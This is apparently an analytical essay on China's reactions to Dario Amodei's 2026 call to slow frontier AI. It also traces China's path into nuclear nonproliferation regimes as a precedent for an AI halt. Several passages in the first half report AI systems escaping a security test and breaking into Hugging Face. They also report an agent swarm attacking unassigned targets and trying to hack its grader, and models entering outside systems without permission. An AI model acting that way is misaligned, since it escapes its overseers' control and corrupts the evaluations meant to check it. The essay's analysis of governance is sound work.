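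The Center for American Progress thinks Washington had already met most of the second condition. American officials had used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks without restricting Chinese open models, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. This assessment seems generous, because the federal scheme for reviewing American models was secret, and Beijing can't confirm that a rule applies equally if it can't read it. A published limit with inspectors from both countries would come much closer to what CCTV asked for.

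CCTV has less authority than a ministry to speak for the government, and demanding that a rival go first is an easy way to put off a decision. Even so, CCTV's demand was about whom the rules would bind, as the third view predicts. It did not say what China would accept in return or what should happen to a country that refused.

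## How Beijing answered the slowdown call of September 2026

Around the end of August, CCTV suggested that outsiders should audit companies such as Anthropic before Washington asks China to restrain its own companies. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), offered something close to that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as Anthropic's employees so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He wanted governments to make other leading companies do the same.

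Within two days, *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, but neither mentioned the evaluators.

This exchange is the closest thing to a direct test of whether Beijing resists less when the stated danger is AI itself. The test is imperfect because Amodei used the same essay to argue for caution, appeal for Chinese cooperation and ask Washington to tighten its chip controls. The meaning of each reply depends on which of these it addressed.

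### What Amodei asked for

Two developments had persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and he thought this could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its unreleased models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, according to Radio France Internationale's *Anthropic阿莫迪：AI研发竞赛亟需放缓* (2026). Amodei described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

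He proposed what he called pacing, in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Because he did not ask for a halt, Chinese officials had no universal ban to accept or reject.

Amodei's plan involved China only in its last step. Washington and its allies would first put evaluators inside the companies and set common limits for those in democracies, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Radio France Internationale compared the talks he had in mind to the Cold War negotiations that limited strategic weapons. The next day, Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

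Stan noted that Amodei wanted Washington to bar China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them, to act against chip smugglers, and to stop Chinese users from reaching foreign data centres remotely. He also wanted action against distillation and better protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wanted these restrictions because he believed a Chinese lead in AI would itself be a grave danger.

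These requests are harder to separate from the safety plan than they look. Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But according to a Reuters report cited in Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. If Chinese labs were six months behind, American labs could delay by six months at most before the lead was gone. To get a year or two, they would need either a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down as well, and Amodei asked for both.

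To Beijing, this meant that American companies would gain time to work on safety by holding China back. A halt agreement would avoid this problem because its threshold for danger wouldn't depend on who was ahead.

Although Amodei talked about catastrophe, his plan had most of the features of containment. The pressure would come from the United States, and American labs would accept limits only while they stayed ahead. Talks would not have brought China any relief from U.S. export controls either. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summed up the step concerning China as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

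### The editorial and the spokesman

*Global Times* published its editorial on September 13, and Beijing Daily reposted the Chinese text as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The editorial opens by likening the proposal to a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for exhausting competition that benefits nobody. It then accuses Amodei of using this reasonable-sounding idea to hide containment, citing the restrictions on chips and equipment, the crackdown on distillation and the protection of model weights.

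The newspaper also objected to the order of his steps. In its reading, the United States would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap, and only then offer conditional talks about slowing down together. This objection is about terms, and a coalition could meet it by halting first and then negotiating.

*Global Times* largely agreed with Amodei about the danger. It wrote that the rapid progress of AI had brought safety risks and the danger of losing control, and that these were problems for all humanity. But it also argued against him on safety grounds, saying that excluding China, one of the world's largest and most open suppliers of AI, would make loss of control more likely and controlling the pace pointless. The newspaper probably did not see all talk of pacing as a trick, since it argued that Amodei's version would fail to make AI safer.

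The *Global Times* complaint about model weights is more worrying for advocates of a halt. It listed protection against theft among the measures meant to contain China. Any agreement to limit dangerous AI would need to stop people stealing the most capable models, since a thief could run a stolen copy without training anything. Members of a halt agreement could expect the same complaint about their security rules, which they would need even if they had no quarrel with Beijing.

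Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a reporter's question the next day by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo had attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

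Guo didn't say whether he meant fear of AI or fear of China. If he meant AI, a Chinese official had dismissed the safety justification itself, which would count against the proposition. If he meant China, he had attacked only the part of the essay that treated a Chinese lead as a threat. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit the second reading better, since fear of losing control of AI wouldn't provoke a confrontation.

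*Global Times* also read the remark as a criticism of Amodei's claims about China, in an article by Chen Qingrui published the same night. Chen listed recent American disclosures as signs that advanced systems were beginning to exceed their developers' limits. Anthropic had found four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had rated its GPT-6 Astra model as critical for cybersecurity. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, complained in the same article that Washington's preoccupation with containing China was pushing safety aside.

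A tabloid report isn't enough to establish what a ministry meant, and Guo may well have had both fears in mind. His call for open development certainly offered nothing to people who wanted AI to slow down.

### Sincere and hostile at once

Hu Xijin, one of China's best-known commentators and the editor of *Global Times* until 2021, gave a fuller reply on September 14 in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026). He wrote that he believed Amodei did want to reduce the risks of AI, and he thought those risks were already appearing in the laboratories of Anthropic and OpenAI. He said almost everyone he knew who used OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, had put it on a separate computer for fear that it would steal their passwords.

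Hu still did not accept the plan. He wrote that Amodei also wanted to use the slowdown to contain Chinese AI, and had said so openly. Hu thought that Chinese models were only three to six months behind American ones and were much cheaper and more widely used, and that American companies therefore needed their Chinese competitors to slow down as much as they needed to slow down themselves. He warned that AI was still part of geopolitics, and that readers should ask how Washington might use a slowdown before they welcomed it.

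Hu thinks Amodei is both sincere about safety and intent on containment, which is a problem for the earlier calculation because it assumed each sender was one or the other. Someone who reasons like Hu can become certain that a sender fears catastrophe and still believe just as strongly that it wants China to stay behind. Better evidence of American fear, such as leaked memos or frightened scientists, would not ease that second worry. A sacrifice that made containment harder, such as letting China have the chips it needed for permitted uses, would at least address it.

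Hu holds no office, and his article does not commit anyone in government to a position. But it shows that a prominent nationalist could publicly accept the safety argument while rejecting everything Amodei wanted to do about China.

### A charge from three days earlier

The commerce ministry seems to have joined in. Stan reported on September 14 that it had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". If the report is accurate, Beijing answered a call for safety with the same charge of hegemony it had made against containment, when the first chip controls were imposed in October 2022. That would be strong evidence against the proposition.

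The ministry almost certainly said it about a US accusation rather than the slowdown call. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry replied on September 9, three days before Amodei published. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called the accusation "another proof" of America's pursuit of technological hegemony and a monopoly of computing power. The two quotations are evidently translations of the same sentence.

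The fuller Chinese version of the ministry's statement shows why readers might still connect it with Amodei. The ministry complained that American security agencies were tying the interests of particular companies to national security. It also objected to unnamed American AI companies whose user agreements exclude customers from whole regions, a description that would fit Anthropic. It accused Washington of building a monopoly in the name of fighting distillation.

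Chinese officials could easily adapt that formula to a safety rule by accusing its drafters of fighting catastrophe in name and building a monopoly in practice. *Global Times* came close to saying this about Amodei, but the ministries did not in their September statements.

### The same spokesman in September and November

Two months later, on November 16, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that resembled one of Amodei's requests. The rule covered remote access to chips and gave the affected data centres 90 days to obtain an American licence, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). Both Chinese ministries replied the next day.

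| Date | Speaker | Answering | Main charge | Threat | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Commerce ministry | US accusations about distillation | Technological hegemony, monopoly of computing power | Countermeasures | Talks on AI between equals |
| September 13 | *Global Times* | Amodei's essay | A Cold War playbook to contain China | None | None |
| September 14 | Foreign ministry | The call by company chiefs to slow down | Fearmongering, confrontation, vicious competition | None | Joint development of AI |
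| November 17 | Commerce ministry | The US rule on remote access | Overstretching national security, abusing export controls | Countermeasures | Return to consultation |
| November 17 | Foreign ministry | The same rule | Economic coercion, long-arm jurisdiction | "Necessary measures" | None |

Guo spoke for the foreign ministry both times. In the September remarks that Xinhua reported, he named no country and made none of the usual accusations against chip controls. In November he called the American rule a typical case of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction. The commerce ministry added that the rule interfered with normal business between Chinese and foreign companies and went against what Xi and Trump had agreed.

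Beijing used harsher language about the November rule, which cited national security, than about Amodei's essay, but the difference may reflect their practical effects. The rule would reduce Chinese companies' access to computing power, while the essay would not affect them until some government acted on it. A Chinese spokesman therefore had good reason to threaten the US Commerce Department but no reason to threaten Amodei. The comparison would be much more informative if Washington had issued an equally restrictive rule and cited loss of control.

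Beijing had some grounds for treating the essay as an early sign of American policy. Amodei had asked for a crackdown on remote access, and Washington announced one nine weeks later. Nothing suggests his essay caused the rule, and the US government had its own reasons for it. Still, a Chinese official who had paid more attention to the chip requests than to the safety argument in September would have felt vindicated by November.

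### A hawkish messenger at a tense moment

Amodei was an unusually bad messenger to China for this call. In his CBS interview he said he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). People's Daily Online carried *Global Times*' count of 12 mentions of China in his essay. Hu contrasted him with Sam Altman, who had not publicly attacked China's open models. Altman also supported the slowdown, so the same call from him, without the chip requests, would have been a cleaner test of how Beijing responds to a proposed slowdown.

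Some of the distrust had little to do with China. The *Global Times* report on People's Daily Online quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Other Americans thought the warning was a marketing ploy. People tend to be suspicious when a company asks for rules that would burden its competitors. Beijing would probably have reacted more mildly if someone without a commercial interest had made the request.

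The distillation accusations had also come out four days before the essay, so Amodei's request for a crackdown must have looked like part of the same campaign. Some of the anger at him may have been meant for the three American agencies.

Guo may have made no threats on September 14 simply because there was no American government measure to retaliate against. Beijing may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel over AI just before Trump and Xi met on September 24. But the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures on September 9, fifteen days before that meeting, so the summit probably doesn't explain Guo's restraint.

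Trump had also made the reply easy. On September 13, the day before Guo spoke, he played down the calls to slow AI, so Beijing didn't have to explain why China would refuse a limit that the United States was ready to accept. It would face that question if it were asked to accept a universal rule.

Most of these difficulties make Beijing's reaction look worse than its reaction to a real universal rule might be. Trump's dismissal is the exception, because it left Chinese officials without a real offer to consider. A real offer would have forced them to decide what to give up, and they might have stopped speaking politely about shared risks.

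### What Beijing did about the same risks

Chinese agencies were meanwhile acting on some of the dangers Amodei had described. China's updated AI safety framework, published that month, covered autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, the two subjects central to his argument. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in his essay for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News. Chen was mainly concerned with political stability, so his support for stronger controls at home is weak evidence of whether he would accept limits from abroad.

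Beijing was also ready to discuss the subject with Washington. In the statement that accused the United States of hegemony, the commerce ministry noted that Xi and Trump had already agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. It said the industry was in a critical period, with risks emerging frequently, and that two major countries should handle those risks responsibly. It asked only that the talks be equal and benefit both sides.

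Chinese newspapers spent a week attacking Amodei's first essay, but it evidently didn't make safety too embarrassing for Xi to discuss with an American president. After the late-September summit, the Chinese and American governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay.

The summit is better evidence than the editorials of what Beijing will accept. Washington had not lifted its chip controls, so Chinese officials don't insist on an end to containment before any cooperation on safety. The channel gave both governments the same role, and neither had to apply to the other for admission. But reporting an incident is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run. A Chinese lab could report incidents every month and still train the most powerful model it could afford, and Beijing faced no penalty for staying silent.

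The two leaders had agreed to hold the dialogue before Amodei published, so his safety warnings cannot explain why Beijing agreed to it. Beijing also did not withdraw over the demand for tighter controls. China appears to have kept its dealings with the American government separate from its dispute with an American company, which it can do only while the company's requests are not yet government policy.

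### After the November rule

The remote-access rule tested that separation. Washington announced it two days before Asia-Pacific leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, China, with Trump already on his way. In its published statement, China's commerce ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures only if the Americans persisted. The ministry could have called off the AI talks, but it left the new safety channel out of the dispute, at least in public.

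Amodei's second essay, also published in November, proposed more American restraint than the first. It called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over all the work of improving themselves. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September, and was delaying its next frontier model.

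For Beijing, though, the offer had hardly improved. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. He still wanted the export controls. American companies would accept more limits than before, but those limits would come from American law, and China would get no inspectors in American data centres and no promise of chips. If the terms matter more to Beijing than the justification, the offer should have won little goodwill, because American restraint did nothing to reassure China about the American lead.

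The December 2 forum in Hong Kong is consistent with that expectation but does not confirm it. Gao Wen, the adviser on AI strategy who called development "paramount" there, did not complain that Anthropic's delay was too short or that the United States had offered too few chips. His objection to restricting development would apply to fair limits as well as unfair ones. But he made an exception for systems that can change their own objectives. If Chinese negotiators adopted that exception, they could discuss a universal limit on such systems without first conceding that AI as a whole should slow down.

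## How China came to join the nuclear nonproliferation regime

China has faced pressure before to accept worldwide limits on a dangerous technology. In 1963 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the first global limit on nuclear weapons. By 2004 it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main group of nuclear exporters. American officials pushed for much of this, sometimes with sanctions or offers of trade, and often justified their demands by citing a danger to everyone.

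As a precedent for a halt agreement, this history has one large defect. China already had the bomb when it joined.

### A treaty with two kinds of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, treats a state as a nuclear power if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons, but they promise not to give them to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return, these members keep the right to civil nuclear power, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

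A state without nuclear weapons also gains some safety when its neighbours promise not to acquire them. The US Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes the theory that a country has less need of nuclear weapons if its rival has also renounced them.

The NPT is therefore not strictly universal, since it binds members differently depending on when they first tested a nuclear device. China first tested one in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. The treaty's text thus put China among the five privileged states, and no vote on its status would be needed if it chose to join.

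### From "a big fraud" to accession

In July 1963, before China had tested a nuclear weapon, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other states could join on the same terms. Underground tests stayed legal, which suited the three countries because they already had large arsenals and could keep testing below ground.

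Beijing had warned Moscow not to accept such an obligation on China's behalf. On July 31, Beijing made a counter-proposal, which Peking Review (1963) printed. Under this proposal, every country, nuclear or not, would promise not to use, make, trade or test nuclear weapons, and would destroy any it had.

On the day of its first nuclear test the following year, the Chinese government called the test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (*Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 1964). It argued that the three powers wanted to consolidate their monopoly and tie everyone else's hands. It added that American threats had compelled China to build the bomb, and that China would not have needed one if the others had accepted abolition. Ma Jihua made much the same argument about AI last September, complaining that American companies want everyone else to slow down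 while they keep running.

Beijing also opposed the NPT for two decades, although China was one of the five countries that the treaty favoured. The Congressional Research Service describes this opposition as a show of unity with the Third World against a treaty that discriminated against developing countries.

China's first and easiest step into the regime was to join the IAEA in 1984, while it still rejected the NPT. The agency helps poorer countries with civil nuclear technology as well as inspecting them, so membership offered China a lot and required little. The head of the Chinese delegation promised a "discreet and responsible attitude" to nuclear trade and said that China would ask its customers to accept inspections.

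According to the Pakistani weapons scientist A. Q. Khan, China gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, along with the blueprint of a weapon China had already tested (cited in Kan, 2015, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*).

Western pressure seems to have pushed Beijing towards the NPT. Western governments shunned China after its army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, and they complained more about its nuclear exports after the Gulf War of 1991. In June 1991 France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, announced that it would join. On August 10 Premier Li Peng said that China had decided in principle to do the same, and China acceded on March 9, 1992.

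Accession limited what China could sell and whom it could help. It did not cost China a single warhead.

### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, required more of China because it would limit China's own weapons. Although the ban would apply equally to all countries, it would leave American weapons designers with far more data than Chinese designers, because the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and China about 45.

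Chinese negotiators first wanted an exemption for "peaceful nuclear explosions", such as bombs used for excavation. They dropped the demand in June 1996 after finding themselves isolated. On August 1 their ambassador insisted that governments should not be able to trigger an inspection with evidence from spies. He also wanted each inspection to require 34 of the 51 votes on the treaty's governing council, eight more than a simple majority. China and the United States settled on 30. As part of the bargain, Beijing agreed to help take the text to the UN General Assembly over India's objections.

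China was still testing during these talks. It conducted its last announced test on July 29 and declared a moratorium the same day, the last of the five powers to do so. In a statement that the IAEA circulated, it called for a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" treaty with universal membership. When the treaty opened for signature in September, China signed second, after the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

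The inspection clause is more encouraging for advocates of a halt than anything China has signed on AI. Beijing accepted that 30 other governments could send inspectors to a Chinese site against its wishes. That rule is stricter than the one in MIRI's draft, which would let China block a surprise inspection. But signing has required little of China because the treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has not ratified it either.

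### Missiles for Pakistan, 1991 to 2002

No treaty covers missile exports, but in 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members follow voluntary guidelines against selling any missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The founders estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear power could build would weigh 500 kilograms. They did not invite China to help write the guidelines, and Chinese officials complained about that for years.

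China's M-11 missile was very close to the limit in the guidelines. It could carry about 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, so Beijing argued that the guidelines did not cover it. Washington answered that the same missile could fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) describes this as the main technical dispute between the two governments. Drafters of a limit on AI training could expect similar arguments about any model just below it.

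In the spring of 1991, newspapers reported that American intelligence had seen M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan. That June the first Bush administration stopped exports to China of fast computers, missile technology and the American satellites that a Chinese state company launched for profit. It would lift the sanctions if China followed the MTCR guidelines.

China conceded this in small steps. In November, Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing, with no Chinese official beside him, that China intended to observe the guidelines. A Chinese spokesman said only that it "may consider" doing so. After Washington asked for something clearer, the foreign ministry said that China intended to abide by them, and in February 1992 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen confirmed this in a letter that neither government published. The ministry then said publicly that China would comply once the United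 States had effectively lifted the sanctions, which Washington did on March 23.

That September President Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and China walked out of talks on limiting arms sales to the Middle East. In November it delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Wolfsthal, who tracked missile exports for the Arms Control Association, thought the delivery might be a direct reply to the F-16 sale. Kan thinks China had probably planned it before the sale.

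The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese entities in August 1993 for shipping missile equipment to Pakistan. American officials said the shipments broke both US law and the international guidelines, according to Scherr and Dybvik (1993), in *China, Pakistan Hit by U.S. Sanctions for Missile Deal*. *Missile Sanctions on China and Pakistan* (1993), from the government broadcaster Voice of America, justified the penalties by citing an American commitment to "tough and effective global rules". Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu called the sanctions a "naked hegemonic act", the news agency PTI reported. He added that China had made its promise on condition that the earlier sanctions ended, and would now have to reconsider it.

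This exchange counts against the proposition. Washington cited a danger to the whole world and guidelines that many governments had accepted, and a Chinese minister replied with the same charge of hegemony that Beijing later made against the first chip controls in 2022. But the guidelines were less universal than Washington described. China had not written them, and they exempted the weapons that worried it most. Wolfsthal supported the sanctions but called this a clear double standard, noting that Chinese planners feared their neighbours' advanced aircraft more than the spread of missiles and that the United States was a leading seller of such aircraft.

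Washington also weakened its own pressure. Within a week of the sanctions, an American official said he was ready at any time to discuss lifting them. Hughes and Martin Marietta, which wanted to sell satellites, lobbied for an exception. Under an agreement reached in October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the United States waived the sanctions. That wording settled the argument about warhead weight in Washington's favour. But Chinese officials still avoided naming the M-11, and their promise covered only complete missiles, although Washington had imposed both sets of sanctions over parts and technology.

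In 1995 American intelligence reported that China was still sending missile parts and technology to Pakistan, along with blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Rawalpindi. By 2000 the Clinton administration had concluded, after eight years, that China had sent complete M-11s as well. It waived those penalties too, in exchange for another promise. On November 21 Beijing said that it would not help any country develop missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons and would publish a list of controlled exports. Washington agreed to resume processing satellite licences, in a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced.

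A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan a dozen shipments of missile components in the first months of 2001, and that September the George W. Bush administration imposed sanctions again. China published its missile export rules in August 2002, two months before Jiang Zemin visited President Bush in Texas. Liu (2002), in *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*, described the rules as a further step in China's own nonproliferation policy rather than as a concession.

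Washington had made concessions three times for much the same promise. The promises had some effect. Kan describes a shift in Chinese transfers from hardware to technical help that was harder to classify, and by 2006 some of the companies under sanctions had begun asking American experts to train them in export control. But with Chinese help Pakistan learned to build its own missiles, and the United States sanctioned one Chinese trader, Li Fangwei, 14 times in ten years over Iran's missile programme. If governments banned exports of AI chips or finished models, trade might shift in the same way, towards designs and visiting engineers.

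### Iran and the unpublished promise, 1997

On Iran, Washington asked China to do more than the universal rule required. Iran belonged to the NPT and was entitled to buy civil nuclear equipment under inspection. The Clinton administration wanted China to end all such sales to Iran, because American officials believed that Iran was secretly seeking weapons and that even inspected projects would help it get them.

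China's reward was access to American reactor technology. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified, among other things, that China was not helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. American companies hoped for contracts worth billions of dollars.

Two years of negotiation ended on October 29, 1997, the day Jiang met Clinton in Washington. China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and to end all cooperation after finishing two existing projects, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*. The projects were a tiny research reactor and a factory for the metal tubes that hold reactor fuel. China had already given up more important sales. It had suspended a deal for two power reactors and cancelled a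 plant that would have prepared uranium for enrichment, according to an official American statement in *Einhorn on PRC Nonproliferation* (2015).

Reporters asked why Clinton had not also demanded concessions on missiles or human rights. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997), an official answered that the law set only nuclear conditions, and that adding others would "move the goalpost" and put the progress so far at risk. This fits Pauly's recommendation to give each demand its own reward. The conditions had also been law since 1985, so Beijing knew roughly what it had to do and what it would get, unlike Chinese companies hoping to buy AI chips today.

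Washington kept some leverage. Every sale would need its own licence, and Einhorn (1998) told Congress in *Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with China* that the United States could refuse new licences and revoke existing ones if China broke its commitments.

Chinese officials publicly denied that they had promised anything. They had put the commitment in writing on condition that it stayed confidential, because it named Iran. It was reportedly a letter from Qian Qichen (Los Angeles Times, *East and West Still Divided Despite Summit*). Four days after the summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Shen Guofang said, "The question of assurance does not exist," and added that China's policy applied to all countries. His remark appears in the Wisconsin Project's *China*, a list of official statements that a congressional critic of the deal had read out to show that they were worth little.

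Beijing had been willing to make a general promise in public. In 1996 American officials learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. China avoided sanctions by announcing that it would not assist any nuclear facility not monitored by IAEA inspectors. Everyone knew the promise was about Pakistan, but the announcement did not name the country.

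In these two cases, whether a rule applied to every country affected what Chinese diplomats could admit more than what they would do. They accepted a rule that singled out a friendly country as long as nobody published it. A halt agreement could hardly depend on secret promises, because its members would need to see one another comply. Applying the same rules to every country is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear sales to Iran.

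Both governments carried out the bargain, though slowly and with some lapses. Clinton sent Congress the certifications on January 12, 1998. Eight days later, according to the Arms Control Association (1998), China's defence minister promised to end sales of anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, a pledge that American negotiators had failed to get at the summit. China waited much longer for American reactors. In 2005 Westinghouse bid to supply four, and it won the deal in December 2006.

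American confidence in China's promise on Iran meanwhile faded. A CIA report in early 2001 dropped an earlier observation that China appeared to be keeping the promise, and in 2003 the agency's director warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away". Kan lists later sales by Chinese companies of graphite, special steel and valves that Iran could use for enrichment. These sales mattered, but were smaller in scale than the plant Beijing had cancelled.

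### The clubs that choose their members

China could join the NPT whenever it liked. The groups that coordinate export controls decide for themselves whom to admit.

In October 1997, two weeks before the summit, China joined the Zangger Committee, whose members supply certain nuclear items only if the IAEA can inspect the facility that receives them. It declined to join the stricter Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell only to countries that open all their nuclear sites to inspection. China had projects in Pakistan and India, which had not opened all of theirs, and American officials said that it was not ready to give those projects up. China applied to the group in January 2004 and joined that May with American support.

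China kept selling reactors to Pakistan after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2010 it agreed to finance two more there, arguing that a 2003 agreement that predated its membership already covered them. American officials called the project inconsistent with China's obligations, but it went ahead. The American position was a little awkward because the group had made an exception for India in 2008.

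China also applied to the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not accept it. In 1998 the Clinton White House had considered backing Chinese membership in return for effective missile controls, and Beijing had replied that it was "actively studying" whether to join. By the time it applied, China had published a control list modelled on the regime's own, but American opponents still feared that membership would give it access to shared intelligence, protection from some sanctions and the power to obstruct decisions. In January 2015 China remained outside the regime, and Washington was still punishing Chinese companies for breaking guidelines that China had no vote on.

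The members had a reasonable case for refusing, since Chinese companies were still shipping missile parts. The scholar Yanping Chen had written in 1994 that disputes over the guidelines arose because China had no part in drafting them. Wolfsthal replied that several other latecomers obeyed them, and that China would probably have broken them even as a founder. China's application doesn't prove Chen right, but it suggests that Beijing wanted to take part and was not just using its exclusion as an excuse. A coalition for an AI halt that turns away an applicant should be able to point to the published condition the applicant failed to meet.

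Beijing objected to enforcement under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President Bush launched in 2003 so that governments could work together to intercept shipments of weapons materials. In 2004, a Chinese spokesman said the initiative might allow "military interception, which is beyond the limits of international law". Chinese officials also had in mind the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter that the United States suspected of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The United States had insisted on an inspection in 1993, and the inspectors found no such ingredients.

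China nevertheless helped with some interceptions. John Bolton, the American official responsible, said in 2004 that it had cooperated in blocking chemicals that North Korea could have used in its nuclear programme. Beijing was apparently willing to help stop individual dangerous cargoes, but not to endorse a standing arrangement that might let other navies stop Chinese ships. If a coalition searched freighters for smuggled AI chips, China would probably bring up the *Yinhe* again.

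### Why Beijing changed

Evan Medeiros, a China specialist who later worked in the Obama White House, gives American diplomacy much of the credit. The Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, a summary of his book of the same name, presents his thesis that Washington played a lasting part in getting Beijing to recognise the dangers of proliferation and then change its behaviour.

Kan concludes that Beijing treated nonproliferation more as part of its relations with Washington than as a commitment to international standards. The timing of China's export rules supports this conclusion. China issued nuclear export rules in September 1997 and further ones in June 1998, each time just before a summit with Clinton, and it issued missile and biological rules in the two months before the summit of October 2002. This history counts against the expectation that a universal rule would carry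 more weight in Beijing than an American request.

Pressure and reward do not explain why American efforts to restrain China had such different results on missiles and on nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return for restraint on missiles, the United States offered relief from sanctions and valuable satellite business, but China mostly responded with statements. China cancelled a uranium plant in Iran when the United States offered reactors in return for nuclear restraint there.

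Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, emphasises socialisation in *Social States* (2008). He argues that Chinese diplomats who spent years in arms control meetings picked up some of the habits and beliefs of the people they met there, and that Beijing came to value those people's praise and dislike their criticism. The test ban is some of his best evidence, because it restricted China's own arsenal and brought no reward comparable to American reactors. As more governments came to favour the ban, China would have stood out more by staying outside it.

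China's retreat on peaceful explosions once it was isolated fits his account well, as does its haste to sign the test ban. But China had just completed a series of tests, so the ban was a smaller sacrifice in September 1996 than it would have been a year earlier, which weakens this evidence. Concern for its image could also discourage Beijing from making concessions. China hid the Iran letter because it wanted developing countries to believe that it did not take American orders about whom to trade with.

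A third explanation is that China's interests changed. In the 1960s it was a poor revolutionary state that had just acquired the bomb and faced two hostile superpowers. By the 1990s it wanted foreign technology, and it had become one of the few countries whose status would fall if many others got the bomb. Wolfsthal also uses interests to explain why China treated missile exports differently. China had lived within range of several countries' missiles for years, had no forces in distant regions that new missiles might threaten, and earned good money as one of the few remaining sellers.

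China seems to have kept its promises most reliably where its leaders had come to share the fear behind the demand. The American officials who negotiated the Iran deal thought so too, though they admitted they were guessing. They believed they had persuaded the Chinese that nuclear help to Iran was dangerous, and that Beijing had also understood it could trade with Iran or the United States but not both.

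Persuasion and pressure are hard to separate here. If American diplomats convinced Beijing of the danger, as Medeiros holds, the meetings where they did so might not have happened without the sanctions and the offer of reactors. Still, Washington described both missile and nuclear sales as threats to the world, and Beijing seems to have believed this about only one of them. The difference in how China responded suggests that warnings of danger work only when Beijing believes them. An AI coalition would therefore gain little by mentioning catastrophic risk in a preamble, but possibly a great deal by convincing Chinese leaders that the risk is real.

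### When China is asked to stop short

In nearly every success, Washington asked China not to sell things it already had, whereas a halt agreement would bar China from building something.

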